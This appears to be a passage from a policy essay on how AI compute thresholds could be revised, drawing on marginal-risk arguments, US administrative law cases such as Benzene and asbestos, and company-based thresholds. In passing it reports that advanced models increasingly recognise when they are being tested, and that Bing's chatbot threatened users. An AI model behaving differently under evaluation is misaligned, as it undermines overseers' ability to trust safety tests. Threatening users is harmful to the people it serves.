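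- A showing of marginal risk. The regulator has to compare the models it wants to cover with closed models, older open-weight models or an ordinary internet search.
- A comparison of costs and benefits, which may have to include milder alternatives as well as the change itself.
- Independent scientific advice. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, cannot begin a rule about a product's cancer risk until a panel of outside scientists has reported. AI has no equivalent body, though *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a role for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

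### One finding under different standards

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. The regulator tests the model on 300 people with no laboratory training. They all attempt a harmless task that needs the same skills as one step in making a dangerous pathogen. A hundred of them have only the internet, a hundred have the internet and an older open-weight model that anyone can already download, and a hundred have the internet and the new model. Ten people succeed with the internet alone, 17 with the older model and 20 with the new one.

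The new model's advantage over the internet is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just above 0 to just under 20. Its advantage over the older model is 3 points, with an interval from −8 to 14. The test has therefore not shown that the new model is more helpful than the older one. The regulator wants to lower the threshold to 2 × 10^25 operations.

| What the regulator must show | Result | Reason |
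|---|---|---|
| A reasonable basis to think that a model below the threshold may present a serious risk | Passes | A controlled test found that the model helped novices |
| Substantial evidence that the model helps novices | Passes | A reasonable person could accept the test, despite the wide interval |
| That models below the threshold more likely than not present a significant risk of mass casualties | Uncertain | The test covered one model and one step of many |
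| Marginal risk compared with the internet | Passes narrowly | The interval only just excludes zero |
| Marginal risk compared with models already released | Fails | Chance could easily explain a 3-point difference |
| Benefits greater than costs | Probably fails | Nobody can say how much the change would reduce the chance of an attack |

The cost-benefit test requires an estimate of how much the change would reduce the chance of an attack, which the evaluation cannot provide. Suppose the lower threshold would cost developers $20 million a year, and an attack would kill 10,000 people, whose lives the regulator values at $10 million each. The harm would be $100 billion, so the change is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of an attack by at least one in 5,000. The evaluation result is compatible with a cut of one in 500 or one in 500,000. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI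 risk too unreliable to settle decisions alone, and would use them mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds. A statute could follow this advice by requiring a finding about capability that the regulator can test directly, for example that a model below the threshold gives novices substantial help with a dangerous task.

The regulator also has to justify a rule for a whole class of models with evidence about one model. The new threshold would cover every model trained with between 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and most of them might be harmless. An open-weight developer could reasonably ask the regulator to show that dangerous capabilities are common in that range, or to designate only the one model, as the European Commission can.

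### The argument from marginal risk

Open-weight developers have an obvious reason to prefer the marginal-risk standard. If a model adds nothing to what people can already do, regulating it burdens the developer without making anyone safer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the most systematic version of this argument. The authors included researchers from Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which all support open models, as well as academics. They proposed six steps for assessing any way of misusing an open-weight model:

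1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open-weight models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When seven earlier studies of misuse were assessed against these steps, six were judged incomplete. The study on biological weapons, for instance, showed that a model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of that information was already online. Two other studies found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in planning an attack.

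The framework does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made them much easier to create and defences were poor. They also acknowledged that the framework cannot weigh a model's benefits against its risks and misses dangers nobody has thought of yet.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took a similar approach a few months later. Its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from smaller models and other technologies such as search engines, and from open-weight models already in circulation. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It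 recommended that the government monitor the risks and consider intervening once marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits.

In July 2024, NTIA stated that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with biological and similar weapons than the internet did. The evidence soon became less reassuring. In May 2025, Anthropic released a closed model, Claude Opus 4, with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic had not proved that the model was dangerous, but acted because it could not show that it was safe, in effect reversing the burden of proof.

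Better evidence on open-weight models in particular has been slow to arrive. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. They add that a comparison made at release cannot show how much harm a model will eventually do, since users may fine-tune away its safeguards. Tests before release have also become harder to trust because advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A statute that required proof of marginal risk today would depend on a kind of study that few people carry out.

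The choice of baseline is a more basic problem. In the example, the new model was 3 points better than the older one, and the regulator would need about 1,300 people in each group for the confidence interval to exclude zero. If each new open-weight model adds 3 points and the regulator always compares it with the one before, five releases would raise the success rate from 10% to 25%, but the regulator might never be able to prove that any single release had an effect.

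A fixed baseline, such as the tools available when the statute passed, would capture the whole increase since then. It would also let the regulator impose duties on a model no more dangerous than those people can already download. A sensible compromise is to use the fixed baseline to decide whether the threshold needs review, and a baseline of currently available tools to decide which duties would still be useful.

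NTIA also recognised that evidence of risk might appear only after a dangerous model was public. It proposed watching closed models, whose abilities usually reach open-weight models some time later, and called this delay the "policymaking runway". Epoch AI now estimates that the delay averages four months. A statute could still make use of this short period by letting the regulator rely on tests of a closed model as evidence about open-weight models that are close to matching it.

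### Whether to wait for evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof can prevent the research needed to meet it. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and a new kind of disaster leaves no data until it happens. For example, the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

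Casper and colleagues also noted that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel interests in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. These cases show that people can abuse the demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong for AI. Researchers already had strong evidence of harm in both disputes, while evidence that AI could cause mass casualties was much thinner in early 2025.

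Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules such as registration, risk assessments and incident reports, since these produce the missing evidence. If a compute threshold for registration is too low, the main harm is that a few companies do unnecessary paperwork.

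Many advocates of evidence-based policy would accept much of this. Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for lighter ones. In the 2025 California report, Bommasani and colleagues replied to the charge that evidence-based policy means waiting for harm. They count modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm, and recommend policies that generate more evidence.

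Other advocates set a stricter test. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Under that view, the regulator in the example could not change the threshold until someone ran a much bigger study.

For open-weight developers, it is not always clear which rules are process rules. A transparency report is paperwork for any developer, but a duty to keep a model secure can amount to a ban on releasing its weights. A statute could deal with this by setting one threshold for reporting and another for duties that might block a release. The regulator could then lower the reporting threshold with fairly weak evidence, but would need strong evidence to lower the other.

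Developers may still worry that reporting will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were necessary. That is a good answer if policymakers weigh the reports fairly, and requiring them to meet a stated burden of proof before tightening the rules would give developers some assurance that they will.

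### The Benzene case

The leading American decision on requiring proof before a rule is tightened is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had limited it in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm) since 1971, and in 1978 it lowered the limit to 1 ppm.

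OSHA had plenty of evidence of harm well above 10 ppm but very little at or below it. It relied instead on a general policy that no level of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless someone clearly proves otherwise, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. OSHA estimated that the lower limit would require companies to invest about $266 million and would reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers. An industry witness calculated that exposure under the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected that calculation but did not make its own estimate.

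The Court set the new limit aside by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens's main opinion held that OSHA first had to find that exposure at the existing limit posed a significant risk. In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, he wrote that OSHA had to show that such a risk was "at least more likely than not".

The opinion left OSHA considerable discretion. A one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly not be significant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. OSHA could choose a point in between. It did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them.

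An AI regulator could easily repeat OSHA's mistake. Evidence that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are dangerous does not show that models trained with 3 × 10^25 are. But the regulator might fill the gap with research on training efficiency, much as scientists use data from high exposures to estimate the risk at low ones. That research suggests a 3 × 10^25 model could match a 10^26 model from about 14 months earlier. A court that followed the Benzene opinion would probably accept that reasoning if the regulator also had some supporting tests of smaller models.

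OSHA proposed a new limit in 1985 and adopted one in 1987, this time with an estimate that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. The limit was again 1 ppm, so the result of the ruling was that OSHA had a much better justification for the same number, nine years later. The Court was not responsible for all of that delay, since OSHA took five years to make a new proposal, but in the meantime workers could legally be exposed to ten times as much benzene.

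The opinion also suggested a way to gather evidence without tightening the limit. OSHA could require employers to monitor the air and give workers medical tests at exposures below the limit, then use the results to lower the limit later. It did something similar for cottonseed mills in 1985. The U.S. Department of Justice later told the Supreme Court that the Secretary of Labor had found too little evidence of significant risk to justify stricter dust limits there, but that medical experts had unanimously recommended health checks that would help measure the risk. The AI equivalent would be a lower threshold, perhaps 10^25 operations, above which developers only had to share test results and report incidents. Casper and colleagues would call this process regulation. Open-weight developers could accept it more easily if the statute said that crossing the lower threshold brought no other duties.

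### Asbestos and the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Benzene case left open whether OSHA also had to show that the benefits of a stricter limit justified its costs. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to, because Congress had told it to protect workers as far as was feasible. By contrast, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA restrict a chemical already on the market if there was a reasonable basis to conclude that it posed an "unreasonable risk", but EPA had to consider the costs and use the "least burdensome" adequate restriction.

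EPA chose asbestos as its test case because the dangers were well known. It began work in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and banned almost all asbestos products in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives over 13 years and cost $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

The Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) threw out most of the ban. The court accepted that asbestos was toxic, but found several faults in EPA's case:

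- EPA had compared a total ban only with doing nothing more. It should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and worked out the costs and benefits of each step up.
- It had not counted lives saved after the year 2000, and then relied on those uncounted lives to justify very expensive parts of the ban. Banning asbestos pipe would have cost between $43 million and $76 million for each life it did count.
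- It had not assessed the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos, some of which also cause cancer.
- It had announced one of its main methods for estimating exposure only after the public hearings were over.

The standard of review also counted against EPA. The Act required substantial evidence, which the Fifth Circuit treated as stricter than the ordinary test of whether a rule is arbitrary. Other courts see little difference between the two.

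Some of these criticisms were fair, and Nakayama (1992) defended the decision as an example of how judges can prevent wasteful regulation. But the decision severely weakened the law. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, finds that after 1991 EPA did not try again to use this power to ban a chemical already in use until Congress rewrote the Act in 2016. According to GAO, EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, out of about 62,000 on the market when its reviews of new chemicals began. The five included asbestos and PCBs, and Congress itself had ordered the PCB restrictions.

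Rothschild disputes the usual explanation that the Act made the burden of proof impossible to meet. Drawing on EPA's archives, Rothschild argues that the agency had enough information to justify the ban on cost-benefit grounds but refused to put numbers on many of the benefits. The White House budget office also spent years arguing that OSHA should handle asbestos instead. If Rothschild is right, a regulator could have met the standard with better analysis. That is only partly reassuring for AI, because EPA had decades of data on asbestos deaths, and an AI regulator would have nothing comparable.

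The 2016 reform removed the "least burdensome" requirement and barred EPA from considering costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, though EPA must still consider them when it chooses a restriction. Congress also ordered EPA to work through existing chemicals on a schedule, so it could no longer avoid difficult cases by doing nothing. In exchange, Republicans obtained broader federal limits on state chemical laws.

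The results came slowly. In 2024 EPA issued rules restricting five chemicals, including a new ban on the only type of asbestos still imported into the country. Industry groups challenged that ban in the Fifth Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the 1991 decision in a brief supporting them. Safety advocates can conclude from this history that a "least burdensome" requirement in an AI statute would probably stop a regulator from ever lowering the threshold. Open-weight developers who want that result could achieve it more honestly with a statute that only lets the regulator raise the threshold.

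### Which requirements slow a regulator least

Making a required finding should take a regulator little time, because an official who wants to lower a threshold should already be able to say why. The requirement still rules out the worst cases, such as a change based only on a general belief that AI is dangerous. The more-likely-than-not standard is also manageable if the finding concerns a capability that the regulator can test, and if the statute allows cautious assumptions, as the Benzene opinion did. Outside scientific advice need not take long if the panel has a deadline, perhaps 60 days, after which the regulator may go ahead without it. Requiring the regulator to give a numerical probability of disaster or analyse every milder alternative is much more burdensome.

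Even the less demanding requirements may take longer to meet than a developer needs to publish a model's weights. A legislature can reduce this problem by accepting weaker proof for a temporary change than for a permanent one, as US drug law does. To put a drug permanently under the strictest controls, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) must consider eight factors and obtain a scientific evaluation from the health department. If the DEA finds an "imminent hazard to the public safety", it can impose the same controls for two years after considering only three of the factors and giving 30 days' notice. It can then extend them once for a year.

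But temporary controls can last a long time. In February 2018 the DEA used this power on all fentanyl-related substances as a class, although it had not studied most of them individually. Congress repeatedly extended the controls and made them permanent in July 2025. An open-weight developer would have reason to fear the same thing, because a compute threshold also covers a whole class of models based on evidence about a few of them.

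The Toxic Substances Control Act has a version of this requirement that fits open-weight models better. EPA can restrict a new chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk while the manufacturer gathers more information, but it must find that an existing chemical "presents" such a risk before restricting it. The weaker standard applies before the chemical is on the market, when a restriction can still prevent all of the exposure. Similarly, a restriction on an open-weight model can prevent all of the exposure only before the weights are published.

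Some statutes let regulators act faster in an emergency but require more proof of danger. OSHA can issue an emergency standard without the usual procedure only if workers face "grave danger", and courts have often blocked these standards. One was OSHA's first attempt to lower the benzene limit, in 1977, which a court suspended two days before it was due to take effect. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would similarly require an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary of Commerce would bear the burden of proof.

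In the earlier example, a "may present" standard would let the regulator temporarily lower the threshold to 2 × 10^25 operations based on the first test. During that time, it could repeat the test with 400 people in each group. If the success rates stayed the same, the confidence interval for the model's advantage over the internet would narrow to between 5 and 15 percentage points, which would be much better support for a permanent change.

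The time limit would have to be far shorter than the two years in drug law, because a delay that long would make most open-weight models obsolete before their release. A 90-day limit would harm the developer much less, provided the old threshold returned automatically if the regulator could not meet the full standard by then. The statute should also bar the regulator from renewing the measure on the same evidence.

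## Measuring the company, or the distance from the leading models

Compute thresholds need frequent changes because training methods improve and budgets grow. Regulators and developers would have less to argue about if the threshold rarely needed changing. A legislature could instead measure something steadier, such as how much a company spends on AI, or choose a criterion that adjusts automatically as the leading models advance.

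### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. They doubt that letting a regulator update a compute threshold would be enough. Governments are short of the technical staff to do it well. Even expert updates would only change the number, and they think training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

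Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI trained it to reason before answering, so it does better on many tasks when it can use more computing power to answer, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing power. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 operations. A regulator could have lowered the threshold enough to cover o1-mini, but that would also have covered weaker models of the same size.

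Counting the compute is getting harder too. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then trains a powerful new model with that design using only 10^25 operations. The statute would have to specify whether the design's origin makes the new model covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several such questions and expect states to answer them differently.

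They would measure the company instead. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect this figure to need fewer changes, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the models, and because legislators without technical training can follow budgets more easily.

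They offer no data for this, and AI budgets have also been growing quickly. If the largest training runs grow tenfold in two years while the price of computing halves, those runs still cost five times as much. But even if the threshold is not very stable, a small open-weight developer's distance from it offers protection. A lab that spends $30 million a year would stay below a $1 billion annual threshold unless someone cut the threshold by 97%. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, by contrast, is only a factor of two below California's compute threshold.

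### What a company test means for open weights

Under a pure company test, the law covers large companies and exempts small laboratories and universities, whatever models they release. A university could publish the weights of a very capable model without having any duties under the law. A company like Meta would be covered even if it published only small models, though its duties could still vary from model to model.

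Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison of AI companies to banks fits open-weight models badly. They argue that a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its own processes fail, while medicines don't usually become riskier after shipping because of something the manufacturer does. A closed model that its developer runs every day is like the bank's product. Once a model's weights are public, other people run it, so it is closer to a shipped medicine. Supervising the company can improve its security and its testing before release, but it can't control the copies afterwards.

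### Two ways to write the test

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) turns the idea of measuring the company into a draft federal statute. Developers would have to publish a safety and security framework if they had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the previous 36 months, with no compute test. The framework must say which models it covers. A developer may exclude models that could not pose a serious catastrophic risk if it explains why, so a large company could publish a small, harmless open-weight model without much extra work.

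The July version of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that lets an official raise thresholds but not lower them, combines a compute threshold with a measure of company size. A developer has duties only if it exceeds 10^26 operations, and its size then determines how many.

| | AI spending over 36 months | Revenue over 36 months | Compute test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's draft | At least $1 billion | None | None | Publish a safety and security framework |
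| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | None | None | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, large | At least $1 billion | More than $50 million | More than 10^26 operations | Also a safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | At least $10 billion | More than $5 billion | More than 10^26 operations | Also continuing review by a licensed outside verifier |

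Suppose a group of universities trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's rates. Ball's framework duty would not apply to them. The FRONTIER Act would still require a transparency report, and its emergency orders could also cover the model, because they apply to any frontier developer according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The compute threshold therefore still matters a lot to small developers under the bill.

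The drafters could easily have avoided this by keeping the revenue floor in the June discussion draft. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that draft covered even ordinary frontier developers only if they had more than $50 million in revenue. The July bill kept the floor only for large developers. Restoring it for everyone would exempt most universities' AI labs if the test counted only the lab's revenue, but a large university as a whole takes in well over $50 million.

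The revenue tests can also produce odd results. A lab that is funded by investors and gives its models away might spend $3 billion in three years and earn $30 million. Ball's draft would cover it, but under the FRONTIER Act it would never be a large developer, however capable its models became. The bill's spending test is awkward too, because it counts money spent on security and evaluation. A company just below $1 billion would move closer to the heavier duties by testing its models more thoroughly.

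Both tests use a rolling 36-month total, so it is fairly easy to predict when a lab will be covered. A lab that has spent $25 million a month for three years has a total of $900 million. If it doubles its monthly spending, the total rises by $25 million a month and reaches $1 billion after four months. If the lab also meets the other tests, the FRONTIER Act gives it 90 days from then to publish its framework.

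### Cheap models, foreign companies and corporate structure

The most serious objection to a company test is that a cheap model can be dangerous. A company might spend $900 million over three years, including $300 million on a single training run. At Heim and Koessler's rates, that run would use about 4.3 × 10^26 operations, over four times California's compute threshold, yet Ball's framework duty would not apply. Like SB 1047's cost test, a spending threshold also exempts larger models as computing gets cheaper.

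Developers can also get capable models without paying for a large training run. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points to distillation and to pruning, which removes less important parts of a model. Both produce smaller models that keep much of the original's behaviour.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-based rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier. They think the leading companies would still need such rules, and they suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They say they have no very good answer for how to regulate everyone else. This is a large concession for open-weight models, because the best of them have been only a few months behind the best closed ones.

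Foreign developers are hard to reach under any threshold, but a spending test makes it harder to know whether they are covered. Anyone can count the parameters of a downloaded model and, if the developer discloses how much data it used, estimate the training compute, but outsiders can't work out the company's research budget that way. Ball's draft relies on spending recognised under US accounting rules, which a private Chinese company has no general reason to follow. A newly covered developer's deadline runs from the date when its audited accounts first recognise the spending, so a company without audited accounts could argue that its deadline never arrives.

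Companies could also try to split their spending between several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such schemes in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. This is convincing for the largest developers, but less so for companies near $1 billion, which are likely to be more numerous and attract less attention.

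The statute's definition of an affiliate determines which related companies' spending counts towards the total. Ball's draft treats ownership of 25% of the voting interests as control. That would stop a large company from hiding its spending in a subsidiary, but if a small open-weight lab sold a 25% voting stake to a technology giant, the giant's spending might also count as the lab's. The FRONTIER Act sets no percentage and refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. The drafters probably meant to include both direct and indirect ownership, and should make that explicit.

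### A threshold that follows the leading models

A legislature could keep measuring models but compare them with the most advanced ones at the time. The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities already does this, so an older model stops meeting it as the leading models improve. But the presumption at 10^25 operations does not change unless the Commission amends it. Maldonado notes that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Each developer therefore has to argue its own case to benefit from the changing definition.

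A statute could also set a relative compute threshold, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that such a rule would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. They expected the number of newly covered models to rise each year under a fixed threshold.

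Suppose the largest training run uses 10^27 operations, so the threshold starts at 10^26, and the largest run grows tenfold every two years. A developer has just published an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. As in the earlier examples, the compute needed to match its abilities halves every eight months.

| Months later | Largest training run | Threshold, at one-tenth | Compute needed to match the open-weight model |
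|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 8 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 16 | 4.6 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 24 | 10^28 | 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

The law covers the model at first, but after about seven months the threshold passes 2 × 10^26 and the developer's continuing duties end without a proposed rule, a comment period or a vote. This is an advantage for open-weight developers over the FRONTIER Act, under which they would have to wait for an official to act and then another 180 days.

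The same movement is a serious problem if the model is dangerous. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is just as able to do so after larger models appear, although society may have become better at defending itself. A relative threshold rises while the compute needed for a given ability falls, so the gap between them widens faster than it would with a fixed threshold. After two years, a new model with the same ability would need only a fortieth of the compute set by the relative threshold, compared with a quarter if the threshold were fixed at 10^26.

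Open-weight developers might argue that the old model is already public, so another like it adds little risk. That is a good argument if the first model with the dangerous ability was open-weight. But if it was a closed model with safeguards, an efficient open-weight developer could match it with a model below the threshold, and releasing that model would put the ability beyond anyone's control for the first time.

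The exact wording also determines whether a relative threshold can fall. A threshold based on the largest run to date can only rise, while one based on the largest run of the past 12 months falls whenever the leading companies start using less compute. Under either wording, one company could raise the threshold for everyone with a single wasteful run. A run of 10^28 operations would immediately move the threshold in the example to 10^27 and exempt most of that company's competitors. Basing the threshold on the third-largest run would make this less likely. The regulator would also need confidential compute figures from the leading companies, and would have to publish the threshold early enough for developers to plan around it.

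Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would address absolute danger better than a relative compute threshold does, but it would give an agency the discretion that open-weight developers want to avoid. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if dangerous abilities trigger the law, developers have a reason not to look for them.

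### Indexing by formula

A statute can also make a threshold change by formula. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, for example, requires companies to notify the US government of large mergers. Congress set the main threshold at $50 million in 2000 and tied it to the size of the economy. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. The Federal Trade Commission publishes the new figure each year but cannot choose it.

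The FRONTIER Act does not index its dollar figures to inflation. The Under Secretary must consider inflation, among other factors, when deciding whether to raise them. Automatic indexing would be easy to add but would make little difference. At 3% inflation, $1 billion would rise to about $1.09 billion after three years, far too little to keep up with AI budgets.

A formula for compute would matter much more, and it could lower the threshold as well as raise it. Congress could have the threshold fall as training becomes more efficient. That would give safety advocates the updates they want and let open-weight developers see the rule years ahead. The rate would be hard to choose, because Epoch AI's plausible range for the time it takes the compute needed for a given performance to halve was roughly five to 14 months. Starting from 10^26, a 14-month halving time gives a threshold of 2.5 × 10^25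 after 28 months, while a five-month halving time gives about 2 × 10^24, which is about 12 times lower.

Congress could avoid guessing by tying the threshold to a measured index of training efficiency. But no government agency has measured training efficiency for decades, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics has measured prices, and whoever calculated the index would have considerable influence over the threshold. A cap on yearly changes would limit that influence. If the formula could lower the threshold only once a year, and by no more than half, a threshold of 10^26 operations could not cover a developer at 2 × 10^25 until the third adjustment.

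## How long each kind of change takes

A formula that can halve a threshold only once a year would suit a developer planning its next model, but it might be far too slow for a regulator worried about an existing one. The two sides disagree about facts as well as priorities. Safety advocates predict that a dangerous capability will reach open-weight models before any restrained procedure can finish. Supporters of restraint predict that regulators will usually foresee problems, that an agency with good evidence can act within a year or so, and that a sensible threshold will rarely need an urgent change. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, gives two reasons to accept the procedure: open consultation makes it harder for companies to capture the regulator, and predictable rules let industry plan.

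Researchers have measured how long ordinary US regulations take, though nobody has done so for AI thresholds.

### How long US agencies take

Agencies look fairly quick if you count only the time after they publish a proposal. *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, examined 361 federal rulemakings and found a median of 401 days, about 13 months, from proposal to final rule. Nearly half took less than a year.

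Rulemakings look much slower when timed from the start of the agency's work. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) followed 16 rules from that point and found an average of about four years, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. For most of the 16, preparing the proposal took at least as long as turning it into a final rule.

The four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took just over a year on average, compared with five and a half years at EPA and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. Sixteen rules are too few to rank agencies, but the SEC had the advantage that the White House did not review its rules. President Trump extended that review to the SEC and most other independent agencies in February 2025, so a new AI regulator could probably avoid review only if Congress exempted it.

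Rules with large economic effects tend to take longer than average. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites the advocacy group Public Citizen's finding that they take about two and a half years from their first listing in the government's regulatory agenda. The average was 4.4 years when the agency also published an early notice asking for views before proposing a rule, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. Agencies may use early notices mainly for complicated or contentious rules, so the notice itself may not cause the extra delay.

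### Whether procedure slows them down

Many legal scholars blame these delays on "ossification", the theory that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many demands to notice and comment that agencies can no longer make important rules in a reasonable time. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checked this against rules that the Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990. Contrary to the theory, the department issued over 50% more rules a year after the mid-1970s, when most of the new demands arrived, and it still completed about 88% of its proposals. Most rules took less than a year from proposal to completion. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), which covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, although the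 effect seemed to weaken or reverse as proposals aged.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had begun timing rules too late in the process and studied mostly uncontroversial ones. Pierce, who admits he is not a neutral observer, thinks ossification affects only high-stakes rules, of which there are roughly a hundred a year. He cites a study of 90 EPA rules that took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. Because a final rule cannot differ much from the proposal, an agency must nearly finish the rule before publishing the proposal. EPA also kept amending many of the rules for years afterwards in response to petitions and lawsuits.

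| Source | Rules studied | When the clock starts | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department rules, 1950–1990 | Proposal | Less than a year for most |
| Cato Institute | 361 federal rules | Proposal | Median of 13 months |
| Legal Planet | Economically significant rules | First listing in the agenda | Average of 2.5 years |
| GAO | 16 rules from four agencies | Start of the agency's work | Average of 4 years |
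| Pierce | 90 EPA rules | Start of the agency's work | Average of 5.5 years |

Pierce seems right to count the time an agency spends drafting its proposal, because a dangerous model could cause harm during that time. Lowering an AI threshold to cover new companies would also be controversial, and controversial rules are the ones he worries about. On the other hand, changing one number in an existing rule should be simpler than writing a pollution standard. Pierce also concedes that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of high-stakes rules. His example of how well agencies can work without court review is a steamboat safety board that Congress created in 1852, and even that board needed up to five years.

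*Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) argues that agencies deliberately time their rules, rushing to complete them when the political climate is favourable and waiting when it is not. If so, a regulator eager to lower an AI threshold could move much faster than average, which is what open-weight developers fear. A reluctant regulator could take years and attribute the delay to the procedure.

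### The cyber incident rule

Arguments over a rule's scope can delay it, as a recent case shows. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. Congress left CISA to define which companies and incidents the law covered, and gave it two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it.

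CISA published its proposal in April 2024, roughly on time, and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. Many of them objected. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists complaints that the proposal covered too many companies and defined an incident so broadly that trivial reports would flood the agency. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and moved the date to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). By July it was aiming for September, partly because a funding lapse had delayed a new round of public meetings, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

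*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final CIRCIA rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10. More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. Khan noted in June that a reportable incident still had no settled definition, and warned that AI laws using the phrase "critical safety incident" could have the same problem.

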